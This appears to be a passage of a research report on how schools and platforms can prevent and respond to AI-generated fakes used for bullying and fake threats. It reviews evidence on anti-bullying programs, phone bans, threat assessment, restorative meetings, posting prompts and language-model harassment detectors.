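Programs may still help teenagers. The ten studies were mostly about ordinary bullying, and several tested KiVa, which began as a program for younger children. In the studies that Polanin's team pooled, participants averaged 13 years old, and programs still reduced cyberbullying. An older meta-analysis of 12 studies, cited by Bezerra and colleagues, found that programs did more to make high school students defend targets (effect size 0.43) than younger students (0.14). Programs may be better at getting teenagers to defend targets than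 at stopping them from bullying.

Students who were already being bullied often benefited more from the programs than other students, though this result depended on a few of the studies. Polanin's review found that programs reduced cybervictimization more in samples with more boys, but Hensums and colleagues found no reliable difference between boys and girls.

Some program components may backfire. Among students who already bullied others often, those in programs with school assemblies or extra playground supervision reported more bullying afterward than comparable students in programs without them. Hensums and colleagues suggest that an assembly could show bullies new methods, make them feel exposed and angry, or advertise their power. It could also teach them to recognize what they do as bullying, so that they report more of it without doing more. This was an exploratory analysis, and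 the programs differed in other ways too, but schools should consider the finding before holding an assembly on how deepfake apps work.

### How long effects last and how well schools deliver

Most studies stop too early to show whether effects last. Fourteen of the 23 bystander studies had no follow-up after the program. In a 2020 report by Polanin's team, the average effect on cyberbullying others was −0.18 both in the eight studies with a follow-up and in the studies that measured it right after the program. The effect on being cyberbullied was slightly smaller at follow-up (−0.11, compared with −0.14 right after the program). These results are encouraging, but the studies with a follow-up may not be typical.

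Longer programs sometimes take time to work. Besides the Dutch KiVa trial, an English program reduced cyberbullying of others after 36 months but not after 24, and a program in another study worked only after three years of continuous use. A school therefore can't tell from one disappointing year whether to keep a program or drop it.

Schools often deliver only part of a program. Among the 28 trials that Balasooriya Lekamge and colleagues reviewed, seven reported that schools followed the program closely and nine reported low or mixed delivery. In the English trial, delivery fell in the third year, after outside facilitators left. The clearest link between delivery and results comes from a Danish program against smoking. Compared with ordinary schools, the odds of smoking were 56 percent lower in the roughly one quarter of schools that delivered the most of the program, 30 percent lower in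 the middle group, and not significantly different in the schools that delivered the least. Well-run schools may have less smoking anyway, so the comparison probably exaggerates what better delivery would achieve.

In nine of those 28 trials, the comparison schools were doing something similar to the program, so the measured effect was smaller than it would have been against schools doing nothing.

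Balasooriya Lekamge and colleagues rated 25 of the 28 trials as being at high risk of bias in how they measured outcomes, mainly because students who knew they had taken the program reported on themselves. The first KiVa trial is somewhat reassuring because classmates' reports showed larger reductions than self-reports did, although the classmates had taken the same lessons. Bias could also make a program look less effective than it is if the lessons lead students to notice more bullying. This risk would be especially high for a program that teaches students about fakes, because students who had never thought of a face swap as bullying might start reporting it.

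The evidence also predates students' access to image generators. Bezerra and colleagues searched until June 2025, but the newest study they included dates from 2020. Polanin's search ended in 2019.

### What should carry over to fakes

Lessons that teach students not to pass things on have the strongest case in theory, because small changes in forwarding can greatly reduce how many people see a fake. Suppose thirty students receive a picture, and everyone who gets it forwards it to an average of 1.2 new students. After five rounds, about 300 students have seen it. If lessons cut forwarding by a fifth, to 0.96 new students each, the total is about 160. Real group chats overlap, so the numbers are only an illustration, but the same reasoning applies whether the picture comes from a camera or an image generator.

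Trials haven't confirmed that lessons can do this online. One meta-analysis in Li and colleagues' overview pooled nine studies of how cyberbullying programs affect bystanders' behavior online, with 2,434 students, and found no significant effect. Henares-Montiel and colleagues reviewed only three interventions for this outcome, and none worked. KiVa's success in getting students to assist bullies less is the best sign that it can be done, but that evidence comes mainly from in-person bullying.

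Empathy lessons could also help with AI fakes, at least those that students make as jokes. Students who think a fake is funny, as those who apologized at Great Valley said they did, might stop after hearing how a target felt. The lessons are less likely to work on a student who fakes evidence to get the target into trouble. It is also unclear whether lessons about classmates help when the target is a teacher or principal, because the programs ask students to protect someone weaker than themselves, and few students see them that way.

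Extra supervision in corridors and playgrounds won't carry over to private chats, which adults can't monitor. Fake threats fall mostly outside these programs. A program's procedures for handling cases still apply to a fake once the school knows who made or forwarded it.

Older programs also don't teach students to check whether evidence is fake before believing it. This is difficult to teach because training helped little in the experiments on faces and voices, and general warnings about deepfakes can undermine trust in real recordings. A better lesson might teach students to ask where the person was at the time and who posted the picture first, rather than to look for visual clues.

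AI-literacy lessons in schools usually cover how the tools work and what the rules are. No trial seems to have tested whether they reduce bullying with fakes. The Prev@cib paper notes that programs against cyberbullying often achieve little beyond teaching students about internet safety. AI-literacy lessons may have the same limit, since a student can know how a deepfake works and still make one. Demonstrating a face-swap app in class may also lead some students to start using it.

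AI could help with practice instead. In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) built a simulated group chat in which a child joins an argument between two AI characters about a "boys only" birthday party. A third character, a mentor, uses a traffic light to prompt the child to stop, think and then act. After one session, 28 children aged 9 to 11 felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages aimed at them or at someone else, but no more able to recognize such messages. The study had no comparison group and measured confidence, not behavior, so it doesn't show that the chat reduces bullying. But the children liked being able to try things without consequences, and it would be easy to build a version that includes a fake of a classmate.

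Testing any of this directly would take a very large trial, because few students are targets of a fake in any year. If 3 percent are targets, as in the Australian survey, and a program cuts that by a fifth, researchers would need about 11,500 independent students in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 100 students per school, and schools that differ as much as in the earlier clustering example, that becomes about 340 schools in each group. The largest British KiVa trial had 118 schools in total. Researchers would do better to measure something more common, such as whether students forwarded a humiliating picture or video of someone in the past year. Schools that already run an anti-bullying program could add the new lessons in a random half of their classes and compare the two halves.

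### Phone rules

Banning phones during the school day limits when students can film, post and look at posts, whatever they think about bullying. Many schools have adopted bans mainly to reduce distraction in class, so any reduction in bullying would be a side benefit.

The most favorable evidence for phone bans comes from Norway, where the economist Sara Abrahamsson compared middle schools that banned smartphones at different times. She found that bullying fell among both girls and boys after a ban. The finding covers bullying in general, not cyberbullying specifically, and her difference-in-differences method assumes that bullying would have followed similar trends across the schools without the bans.

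Research in England and Florida gives less reason to expect a large change. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared English secondary schools with strict and permissive phone rules. Students in the strict schools used their phones less during school hours but not overall, and their mental wellbeing was no better. In Florida, David Figlio and Umut Özek found that enforcing a ban led to more suspensions at first, especially of Black students, and to better test scores in the second year. Wellbeing and suspensions aren't measures of cyberbullying, but the English finding about total phone use matters for fakes because students can still post them after school.

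Some known cases depended on phones at school. A phone ban that students obey would prevent a threat sent over AirDrop at lunch, as in Shelby Township, and reduce the viewing of fake accounts during the school day, as at Great Valley. It would also make it harder to record a teacher's voice in class, although a hidden phone could still capture enough speech for a clone. It would do little about photos copied from the school website or accounts set up at home, as most of those at Great Valley apparently were.

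A phone ban could also delay help. If a fake appears during the school day, the target and her friends may not find out until school ends, while strangers elsewhere are already sharing it, and the school would have to hear about it from someone else. If the fake spreads in the evening, the target still arrives at school the next morning among people who have seen it.

Phone rules are easier to evaluate than lessons because schools introduce them on a known date, often before other schools do. Researchers could survey students at schools with and without a new rule, before and after it starts, and ask whether fakes spread during school hours or at home. If bans only move the sharing to the evening, fewer fakes would spread at school but the total would stay the same.

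## How schools handle a fake once it appears

By asking the girl in the stolen-money picture to explain herself, the deputy head makes the school's first decision about the fake, probably without a rule to follow. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2024 survey, 60 percent of teachers hadn't heard of their school or district sharing any policy on real or fake sexual images, according to K-12 Dive, a US education news site. Sexual images get the most attention, so policies on other fakes are probably rarer. Banerji reported in November 2026 that many educators also know little about the risk.

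*Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026) describes districts that now include deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies, and an Illinois law that directs every school to do so. Daniel Krause, the principal of an Illinois high school, said his district added a definition of deepfakes to prevent arguments that its cyberbullying rules don't cover them. This helps in cases that a strict definition of bullying can leave out, such as a single upload or a fake of a teacher.

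### Receiving the report

Before a school can use any of these rules, someone has to tell an adult. In the RAND survey of students about threats, some students doubted that most threats get reported. Of those, 25 percent thought the main reason was that students didn't want to get anyone in trouble, 17 percent that students didn't trust they would stay anonymous, and 12 percent that students didn't trust the school to act. Only 6 percent thought students didn't know how to report, so a new online form would do little unless students believed it was anonymous. A student in a humiliating clip has another reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means showing it to an adult.

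The adult's first reaction can determine whether the student says any more. Kristin Woelfel, a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Banerji that it can also affect how a student gets past the incident. In *Bullying and Cyberbullying in Childhood and Adolescence*, a review written mainly for health workers, Shahrour and Ibrahim (2026) warn that disbelief may deter young people from disclosing bullying. They recommend starting with what happened and how it affected the child, and considering the sender's intention later. This advice is inferred from related studies, since nobody seems to have tested different first responses to a report of a fake.

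A report can also get lost as it passes from one adult to another. Jeff Wardle, the principal of Buffalo Grove High School in Illinois, has made one associate principal the point person for deepfakes, so that teachers know where to send a report and one person sees every complaint about the same account.

### Keeping evidence without spreading it

Woelfel says schools should ask teachers and students not to save or share a fake, as many schools already do with other harmful images. But if everyone obeys and the platform then deletes the post, the school may have no record of what it showed or who forwarded it. The point person could avoid this by saving a copy of the post, with the account name, web address and time, before anyone asks for removal, and keeping it where few people can open it. Copying a sexual image of a student may be a crime, so the school should ask the police before saving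 one.

Adults can spread a fake while trying to deal with it. A teacher who sends a clip to six colleagues to ask whether they have seen it creates six more copies. The parent in Carmel first saw the racist videos on a coworker's phone. Staff can describe a clip to each other instead of sending it.

### Deciding whether it is genuine

A school hardly needs to know whether AI was involved when a fake mocks a student, as in the clip of the boy crying in a nappy. It needs to know when a fake shows misconduct, because if it took the fake for real, it would punish the target.

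Detection software is too unreliable to establish on its own whether a picture is fake, but a school can check things that a platform can't. The deputy head could ask the teacher whether any money is missing and where the bag was that day. She could also look for the photo the boy started from. If the girl's public profile has a picture with the same expression and the same strand of hair across her face, the theft picture is almost certainly a fake.

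These checks take time, and the school has to decide how to treat the accused person in the meantime. The Carmel district took three days to announce that the videos there were fake, and the Pikesville principal spent about three months on leave. Leave may be unavoidable for a principal whose school is receiving threats. A student accused only because of a picture can usually stay in class while staff investigate, since this would do little harm even if she turned out to be guilty.

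Schools can also wrongly dismiss real evidence as AI. *Teacher says IDEA Public Schools fired him over 'deepfake AI' claim* (Romero, 2026) describes a teacher who says he lost his job over a deepfake accusation that followed his report of a suspected drug on campus. If his account, which is one side of a dispute, is accurate, it shows that an employee can be fired when a school wrongly decides that something is fake. Staff should check a recording of a threat the same way whether a student presents it as evidence or says it is fake, starting by asking for the original file.

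### Protecting the person in the fake

The girl needs the school to stop classmates from calling her a thief while it investigates. She may also need a counselor, a trusted adult to go to during the day and a say in who hears about the picture. Adults often tell a student to put the phone away, but Shahrour and Ibrahim (2026) point out in *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* that this can cut her off from friends and schoolwork while the material stays online.

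Schools sometimes punish a target because they notice her reaction first. The Associated Press article *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools* describes a Louisiana girl whose school expelled her for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making sexual AI images of her and her friends. The authorities charged two boys only later. The same could happen with a non-sexual fake, since staff can see a fight in a corridor more easily than messages in a group chat.

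K-12 Dive reported that only 36 percent of teachers in the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey said their school had a fair process that adequately supported victims of sexual deepfakes. Teachers may not know about help that a counselor gives in private, so the figure could understate what schools do. The finding concerns sexual images, for which US schools have duties under Title IX, a federal law against sex discrimination, so a student targeted by a non-sexual fake may get less help.

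### Finding the maker, telling parents and asking for removal

A school can often trace a fake to its first post by asking each student in the chat to show who sent the picture and when. In Kingston, Michigan, officials had identified and interviewed suspects by the day after the fake threat appeared. But the first post may have come from an anonymous account, as in the girl's case, or from somebody who posted a picture that a friend made. Students will then suggest names, and the student they name most often may simply be whoever last argued with the target.

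Krause and Wardle both said they would involve the police officer assigned to their school, and local police if a case seemed to need investigation. Police can obtain account records that a school can't. But involving them can turn a joke that a counselor might have handled into a criminal case, so a school should first check whether the fake includes a threat, a sexual image or a serious false accusation.

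The school should tell the target's parents before other parents, ideally giving them a named contact and an account of what it has already done. A message to everyone else is harder to write because a vague one can anger parents once they learn more, as Carmel's did, and a detailed one can send curious students looking for the fake. The school can describe the kind of content and any safety risk without naming the target or the account.

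Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center said in an article carried by Education Week (2025) that many parents wrongly assume schools are already addressing deepfakes. Wardle has been preparing a presentation for parents that defines deepfakes and identifies the apps students use. It would at least correct that assumption before an incident.

Few schools seem to help with removal. Five percent of the teachers surveyed said their school had provided resources to help victims get sexual deepfakes taken off social media or other platforms. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a verified request, but it doesn't cover a fake picture of a girl stealing money. To get that removed, she or her parents must rely on the platform's own rules against impersonation or harassment. A school can save them time by supplying the web addresses it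 recorded earlier. It can also check which photos it publishes. In the British survey of heads reported by Lucas, fewer than half said their process for getting consent to use pupils' images addressed the risk of AI deepfakes.

### Fake threats

A school can spend a day checking a mocking video, but it has to respond to a threat before it knows whether the threat is real. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Anonymized Threat Response Guidance* (2024) recommends treating every threat as "initially credible" and considering how visible and intense the first response should be, while staying ready to scale it up quickly. An officer at the gate and a search of the building may be enough while staff try to trace the message.

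Schools can't close for every threat because there are too many. US schools recorded about 480,000 student threats of physical attack in the 2007–08 school year, 20,260 of them involving a weapon, according to figures cited in *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012). Few of those threats led to serious violence, but many schools responded with zero tolerance, removing the student whatever the circumstances.

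The Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell and a colleague developed at the University of Virginia, offer an alternative. Each school trains a small team, usually an administrator, a police officer and one or more mental health professionals. The team follows a seven-step decision tree and considers what the student said, to whom and why, because "I'm gonna kill you" can be a joke, an outburst or a plan. If the team finds no serious danger, it classifies the threat as transient, and an administrator can often resolve it alone. Otherwise it classifies the threat as substantive, takes protective measures and does a fuller assessment. In both cases the team tries to resolve the conflict behind the threat.

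In the main trial, one school division (the local body that runs public schools) agreed to have its 40 schools randomly assigned to receive the training either immediately or a year later, with 20 schools in each group. During that year, the schools identified 201 students who had made threats, divided almost equally between the two groups.

| What happened to students who made threats | Trained schools | Other schools |
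|---|---|---|
| Received counseling | 56% | 25% |
| School held a parent conference | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Moved to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

Students in the trained schools were about half as likely to receive a long-term suspension, based on the percentages in Cornell and Lovegrove's table. Cornell and Lovegrove describe them as about one-third as likely, which treats an odds ratio of 0.35 as a risk ratio. The difference is still large, but the guidelines are designed to keep students in school, so the trial partly measured whether trained staff followed them. It couldn't show whether the schools were safer, because only seven students carried out their threats. Most of the schools were elementary schools, whereas most known fakes come from older students.

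Later studies are larger but less rigorous. Cornell and Lovegrove found that among 1,795 Virginia schools, those that had chosen to use the guidelines had 19 percent fewer long-term suspensions than the others. Schools that choose such a program may already be less inclined to suspend. In Florida, Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* that 10.9 percent of 14,126 assessed cases led to an attack and 38 cases led to a serious injury. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* summarizes an earlier study in which students tried to carry out only 2.5 percent of 844 threats. The two studies may have counted attacks differently, but neither supports treating every threat as empty.

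The classification is also uncertain. Raters who independently judged 148 written cases agreed 70 percent of the time on whether a threat was transient or substantive, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. However, threats that teams called substantive were 36 times more likely to be attempted, so the distinction does separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones.

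There is little independent evidence on threat assessment in schools. A review cited in *Holding collaboration together*, a 2026 study of another threat assessment model, found that 18 of 23 articles concerned versions of the Virginia model. Cornell has helped write much of that research and has a financial interest in the training, as Maeng, Cornell and colleagues disclose in *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (2024). Cornell told EdSurge, in *Schools Are Desperate to Stop Violence. Will These New Guidelines Help?* (2024), that schools use the term "threat assessment" for varying practices, some without supporting evidence. One school psychologist quoted in *School Safety Concerns and Solutions* knew of no threat assessment team, and described incidents going straight to the police and students being suspended or expelled.

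Considering context would help schools handle many fake threats. ProPublica described a Tennessee boy who made a joke video for friends. One of them copied it and sent it to other students on Snapchat. A parent reported it, and the school called the police. Strangers had taken the video as a threat, though his friends understood it was a joke. A threat assessment team could learn that context by talking to the friends and checking the original chat.

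### When the threat carries somebody else's name

Threat assessment starts with the student who made the threat, so an impersonator can lead the school to the wrong student. In November 2021, a 12-year-old at a charter school in Pembroke Pines, Florida, allegedly used a 13-year-old classmate's information to open an email address and several Instagram accounts, then sent threats to herself and others. Police arrested the 13-year-old, who spent 14 days in juvenile detention, according to Local 10's *7th-grader handcuffed, placed in detention for bomb threat she didn’t commit* (2022). She repeatedly told the authorities that she hadn't done it. In a lawsuit, her family says police arrested her after finding no immediate threat to the school, the Miami Herald reported.

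Law Officer's *12-year-old girl frames classmate, causing arrest, before 'malicious' impersonation discovered* (2022) reports that the police said they had witness statements and other evidence, and that prosecutors had agreed to the arrest. The police also said the arrested girl's family at first declined to cooperate, as the law allowed. In December her mother gave them information that led to a subpoena for the IP addresses (which identify internet connections) used to send the messages. The first results came on January 18, 60 days after the threats, and contradicted the 12-year-old's story. Five more subpoenas and two search warrants led the police to clear the older girl and charge the younger one.

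No one reported any use of AI. With it, the 12-year-old could have added a picture of her classmate holding a gun or a message in the classmate's voice, which would have made her story harder to doubt. An impersonator can copy the name, face and voice on a threat, so they are weak evidence of who sent it. Police may still have to visit the student it appears to come from, in case the threat is real. They can search for a weapon and ask for her phone without treating her as guilty, and request account records on day 1 instead of day 32.

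When a threat appears under a student's name, the school can ask her to stay home with a parent for a morning without recording a suspension. It should also consider whether she could be the target, because someone may have put her name on the threat to hurt her.

### Punishment and repair

Suspension is the familiar response once a school knows who made a fake. In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey, 71 percent of teachers said that students caught sharing sexual deepfakes were referred to the police, expelled or suspended for more than three days. That figure covers only sexual deepfakes and only students who were caught. A mocking video of a teacher may bring a lighter punishment, and one of the principal may bring a heavier one. In some countries, the law limits a school's power to punish a student who makes and posts a fake at home.

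Suspension gives the target some time away from the maker and shows other students that the school took the fake seriously. But a suspended student can continue the abuse online from home. Cornell and Lovegrove cite research in which suspended students went on to misbehave more often, and other studies linking suspension to truancy and dropping out. Suspended students were often in trouble already, so suspension probably explains only part of the difference.

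Trials of alternatives to suspension have a measurement problem. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, a systematic review, includes randomized studies ranging from group counseling for 20 students to a program in 24 middle schools. Many of these studies measure results by counting suspensions, which are decisions made by the school. A fall in suspensions could mean that students behaved better or that staff became more lenient, a difference that matters to a student targeted by a fake.

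Restorative practice brings together the person who caused harm and the person harmed to discuss what happened and agree on how to repair it. Wardle holds "reentry meetings", where suspended students talk with those they affected before they share a classroom again. He hopes to include restorative practices even when the police are involved, which would let a school pursue both punishment and repair.

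The strongest argument for using this approach with fakes is that the maker can tell everyone in the chat that the picture was false, which a suspension doesn't accomplish. As part of the repair, the student could agree to post that correction, delete the files and name the other accounts. Like empathy lessons, a meeting is more promising for a student who thought a clip was funny than for one who framed a classmate on purpose and may use the meeting to do it again.

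The main risk of a face-to-face meeting is to the target. Shahrour and Ibrahim warn that holding one without first checking that it is safe may repeat the imbalance of power. A girl facing a popular boy may accept an apology she doesn't believe, because an adult is waiting for her to. In KiVa, staff avoid some of this by talking to the target and the bullies separately before any joint follow-up. A school could do the same, let the target refuse the meeting without consequences, and ask again a few weeks later whether the abuse has stopped.

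The trial evidence on restorative practice is indirect. The English program that reduced cyberbullying of others after 36 months, but not after 24, trained staff in restorative practice. It also included classroom lessons and groups of staff and students who worked on school policies, so we can't tell from the trial which part made the difference. No trial seems to have compared a restorative meeting with a suspension as a response to a fake. Schools that see several cases a year could record what they did in each case and whether the target faced further abuse within three months.

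### Support for students who don't tell anyone

Most of the steps above depend on a report, and some students will never make one. Researchers in Norway developed NettOpp, an app for 11- to 16-year-olds, partly because students find it hard to tell others about cyberbullying. The app explains what cyberbullying is, what a target can do and the relevant Norwegian law. It also offers exercises for breathing, sleep, relaxation and dealing with upsetting thoughts about events online.

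Høgsdal, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of an app to prevent negative outcomes of cyberbullying*, randomly assigned 32 schools with 586 participating pupils to get the app either during the study or afterward. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the app had no significant effect on mental health, wellbeing or trauma symptoms. Cyberbullying became less common during the study in both groups, including among pupils who never opened the app.

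The trial provides little evidence of how well the app works for targets. Fifty-eight percent of the pupils who were offered it never used it, and only 108 of the 586 had been cyberbullied at the start, so most had little need for it. More pupils also dropped out of the app group, where 58 percent answered all three questionnaires, compared with 75 percent of the others.

When the researchers separately analysed the 108 pupils who had used the app, they found fewer hyperactivity problems. But this was one of several outcomes, and pupils who choose to open such an app may differ from those who don't. Users also reported more negative incidents online. They may have opened the app because something had happened to them, or the app may have made them more likely to notice such incidents.

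A fairer test would offer the app only to students who have recently been targeted. Researchers could find them with a confidential questionnaire, so students wouldn't have to tell a teacher first. The app would also need to give students who appear in a fake practical advice that NettOpp's exercises don't provide, such as how to save evidence, how to report an account and which adult at school to contact.

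## Posting prompts, reporting, detection and age limits on platforms

No teacher could see the group chat on the evening the boy posted the stolen-money picture. The company that runs the app could have asked him to reconsider before he posted, and its moderators could have deleted the picture afterward. The company could also have closed his account if he was too young to have one. Most research on these measures concerns hostile words, but a fake picture may be posted without any.

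### Prompts before posting

A posting prompt asks people to reconsider a hurtful post before anyone else sees it. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had all introduced one by 2021, but Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) noted in *Reconsidering Tweets* that no platform had shared detailed findings on whether prompts worked. Their own experiment had a strong design, but it tested a prompt on Twitter (now X), which employed all three researchers and paid for the study.

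For six weeks in early 2021, Twitter's software scored English replies for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. The first time someone tried to send a reply that scored above a set level, the experiment randomly assigned them to one of two groups. One group got a prompt, up to twice a day, that showed their reply again with buttons to send, edit or delete it, while the other group got no prompts. The experiment included 219,052 people. Reviewers judged 95 percent of a sample of the flagged replies to be toxic.

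People who got prompts sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies, 6.4 percent fewer than the other group's 6.2. The two groups sent about the same number of replies overall, so the prompts didn't discourage people from taking part.

After seeing a prompt, people sent 69 percent of replies unchanged, edited 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. The researchers examined 100 of the edits and found that 37 made the reply less offensive and 3 made it more offensive. The other 60 left it as offensive as before, often because the writer had only put asterisks in a swear word. About one prompt in six therefore led to a cancelled or milder reply.

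The prompts also had a small effect on later behavior. In the prompted group, 4.3 percent fewer people wrote at least two offensive replies, and 12.9 percent fewer wrote at least five. (Katsaros and colleagues give 20 percent for the second figure in their discussion section, which doesn't match their counts.) Prompted users also received slightly fewer offensive replies.

But the prompt became less effective each time people saw it. They cancelled 11 percent of replies the first time and fewer after that. The same decline occurred among people who often wrote offensive replies, though their reaction to the first prompt had been much like everyone else's. Some of the decline may have occurred because people held back before typing anything, but Katsaros and colleagues concluded that platforms would need to keep changing the prompt's wording or design.

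### Whether a prompt would catch a fake

Twitter's prompt would have missed the stolen-money picture because it checked only the text of replies, and the boy uploaded a picture as a new post. Even a version that checked new posts would probably have missed a caption such as "someone's short of lunch money", which contains no threat or insult.

Software could examine the picture instead, but it could not detect that the girl never took the money. A platform could avoid that problem by asking the same question about every picture of another person, such as "Does she know you're posting this?" Most of those pictures would be harmless, though, and users would soon learn to tap past the question. The effect of the Twitter prompt wore off even though the prompt was nearly always justified. A prompt that appeared only for files with a provenance mark, a label showing that AI made them, would interrupt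 fewer people, but it would work only if the image generator added a mark and the mark survived a screenshot.

The prompt may also come too late for someone who makes a fake. Katsaros and colleagues designed it for people in a "hot state", who type something in anger and regret it. The boy had already picked a photo, described a theft to an image generator and opened an anonymous account, so a few more seconds would probably not have changed his mind.

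The students who forward a fake act much faster, so a prompt might work better on them. In the earlier forwarding example, about 300 students had seen a picture after five rounds. If a prompt made people cancel 9 percent of forwards, as Twitter users did with their replies, about 230 would have seen it. It is unknown whether teenagers would cancel a joke about a classmate as readily as Twitter users cancelled an insult. This would be worth testing because a messaging app can detect that a user is forwarding a picture without analyzing what it shows.

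### Reporting and removal

Once a post is up, platforms rely heavily on users to report it. Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* that platforms mostly advise people to save evidence, report, block or ignore. This leaves targets to act after the harm has happened, and they may learn little about what the moderators decided.

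A fake account is easier to report than a fake scene. A moderator can check the account against the real person's details, and TikTok removed accounts for impersonating teachers at Great Valley. The stolen-money picture shows a girl with her hand in a bag, with no nudity, threat or insult for a moderator to act on. Whoever reports it has to explain that the scene never happened, and a statement from the school that no money is missing should carry more weight than the girl's own denial.

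Speed matters because most of the damage happens early. The picture reached most of the year group by evening, so removing it the next day would mainly protect the girl from later copies. The share of reported posts that a platform eventually removes is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects students. The number of people who saw each fake between the first report and its removal would be more useful. Outside researchers could post fakes of consenting volunteers from test accounts, report them and time the platform's response.

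Platforms can also encourage bystanders to report. *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which bystanders reported more abuse when the platform highlighted the size of the audience. This could help when the target hasn't seen the fake or is afraid to draw attention to it.

Explaining rules and removals to users may also help. According to research that Katsaros and colleagues review, Reddit users who got an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have another one removed. New members of Reddit's science forum also followed the rules more often when the forum displayed them. These studies concerned public forums with posted rules, and an anonymous student who expects to lose the account anyway has less reason to listen. An explanation could still help a student who forwarded the picture and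 didn't think that counted as bullying.

### Software that looks for bullying

Automatic detection could find abuse that nobody reports, but bullying is hard to recognize in a single message. "Nice jacket" can be a compliment or part of repeated mockery. Lu and colleagues tested whether a language model that is given the conversation detects bullying better than software that checks messages one by one.

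The study used 80,053 Instagram direct messages donated by 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of whom had recently been through a suicidal crisis or had experience of cyberbullying. Young adults read a sample of the messages, each with the ten before it. They labeled as harassment only 41 of the 7,528 messages that the adolescents had received. The new detector used one language model to read each message together with the previous 50 and decide whether it was harassment. A second model then rechecked every message the first had flagged, with instructions to be more cautious.

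The table compares this detector with two older kinds, after the researchers set aside three messages that they had used as examples.

| Detector | Harassing messages caught (of 40) | False alarms (among 7,485 others) | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models reading the conversation | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| Standard toxicity classifier | 13 | 135 | 9% |
| 30 classifiers voting together | 16 | 82 | 16% |

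The language models caught the most harassment, but about four in five of their alarms were false. In a school where 1,000 students each receive 50 messages a day, the same rates would produce nearly 900 alarms a day. About 160 would be correct, and the models would miss about 100 other harassing messages. The adolescents in the study were at higher risk than most, so harassment would probably be rarer in an ordinary school, and a larger share of the alarms would be false.

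The detector may also do worse on new conversations, because Lu and colleagues refined the models' instructions using the results on these same messages. With only 40 cases of harassment, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 45 to 74 percent.

People found the task hard too. The two labelers who read each message agreed 97 percent of the time, but mainly because almost every message was harmless. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.11 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two labelers rarely marked the same messages as harassment, and a third person had to settle the disagreements. The researchers used the language model Llama 4 Scout, and newer models may well do better, but a detector's success is hard to measure when the people grading it disagree this much.

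Several of the messages the detector missed were indirect insults, such as one the researchers paraphrased as "the entirety of her pictures are really hideous". Classmates who pass around a fake are likely to talk this way, often in a chat the target isn't in.

Better detectors would need more examples of real bullying, but privacy law and ethics rules limit access to conversations between minors, so some researchers ask language models to write the examples. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared such dialogues with ones that teenagers had written while playing the roles of bully, victim and supporters. The models reproduced the broad pattern, including who had power over whom, but distorted how much abuse there was, who committed it and how it escalated. OpenAI's GPT-4o toned down the abuse and xAI's Grok 2 exaggerated it. Meta's Llama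 3.3 came closest but blurred the differences between roles.

The invented dialogues can still be useful. In earlier work that Kazemi and colleagues cite, detectors trained on them did almost as well as detectors trained on authentic data. The comparison is also limited because teenagers who role-play bullying may not write as they would in a real quarrel. In one role-play scenario, which is close to a mocking deepfake, classmates ridicule a shy student after a video of his awkward dancing spreads online. But both sets contain only the conversation, so a detector trained on them would learn how students talk about a video and nothing about the video itself.

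Finding copies of a fake is easier than recognizing the fake. Once a moderator has decided that a picture is false, software can compare other uploads with it and remove the matches without analyzing what the picture shows. A simple comparison can miss copies that have been cropped or edited, and each company can search only its own service.

### Private chats and phone-to-phone sharing

These measures don't help much where the company can't see the post. In end-to-end encrypted chats, such as those on WhatsApp, only the participants can read the messages, so moderators usually see a picture only if someone in the chat reports it. AirDrop, which the student in Shelby Township allegedly used to send a threat at lunch, passes files directly from one phone to another, so there is no post to take down.

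Much cyberbullying happens outside social media. eSafety found that Australian children's most recent experiences of it were spread fairly evenly across social media, games and messaging. The share on social media grew with age, reaching almost half among 13- to 15-year-olds who had been cyberbullied. Even perfect moderation of social media would therefore miss about half of the most recent incidents in that age group, and some of the incidents on social media presumably took place in private messages.

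Measures that run on the phone can still work when messages are encrypted. A messaging app could show a prompt before it encrypts a picture, without the company seeing it. The other people in the chat can also see what is posted, and researchers have begun to build AI tools to help them respond.

### AI tools for bystanders and targets

Bystanders often stay silent because they don't know what to say. Qin and colleagues built EmojiGen to help them reply. The user picks an emoji, such as a hug for the target or an angry face for the bully, and a language model turns it into a short comment that fits the post.

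Researchers tested the tool EmojiGen on 90 adults, with an average age of 27, who said they normally ignored cyberbullying or responded only indirectly, for example by reporting it. Each person spent about ten minutes on a mock social network with nine posts, each with one bullying comment. Those with EmojiGen wrote an average of 4.9 comments supporting the targets, compared with 2.1 among those without it. They also confronted bullies more often and felt less anxious about stepping in. Most used the tool's words unchanged.

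Qin and colleagues used a broad measure of support that counted 97 percent of all comments under the posts, so a friendly remark about a new dress would probably have qualified even if it ignored the bully. Defending a stranger on a mock network has no social consequences, whereas a fourteen-year-old who defends the girl in a group chat has to face the same people the next morning. The tool may help people find the words, but the experiment couldn't test a separate obstacle, the fear of becoming the next target.

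With fakes, the bystander also may not know what is true. "Leave her alone" is a good reply whether or not the girl took the money. A tool that suggested "she'd never do that" could be wrong, and one that suggested forgiving her would make a false accusation worse.

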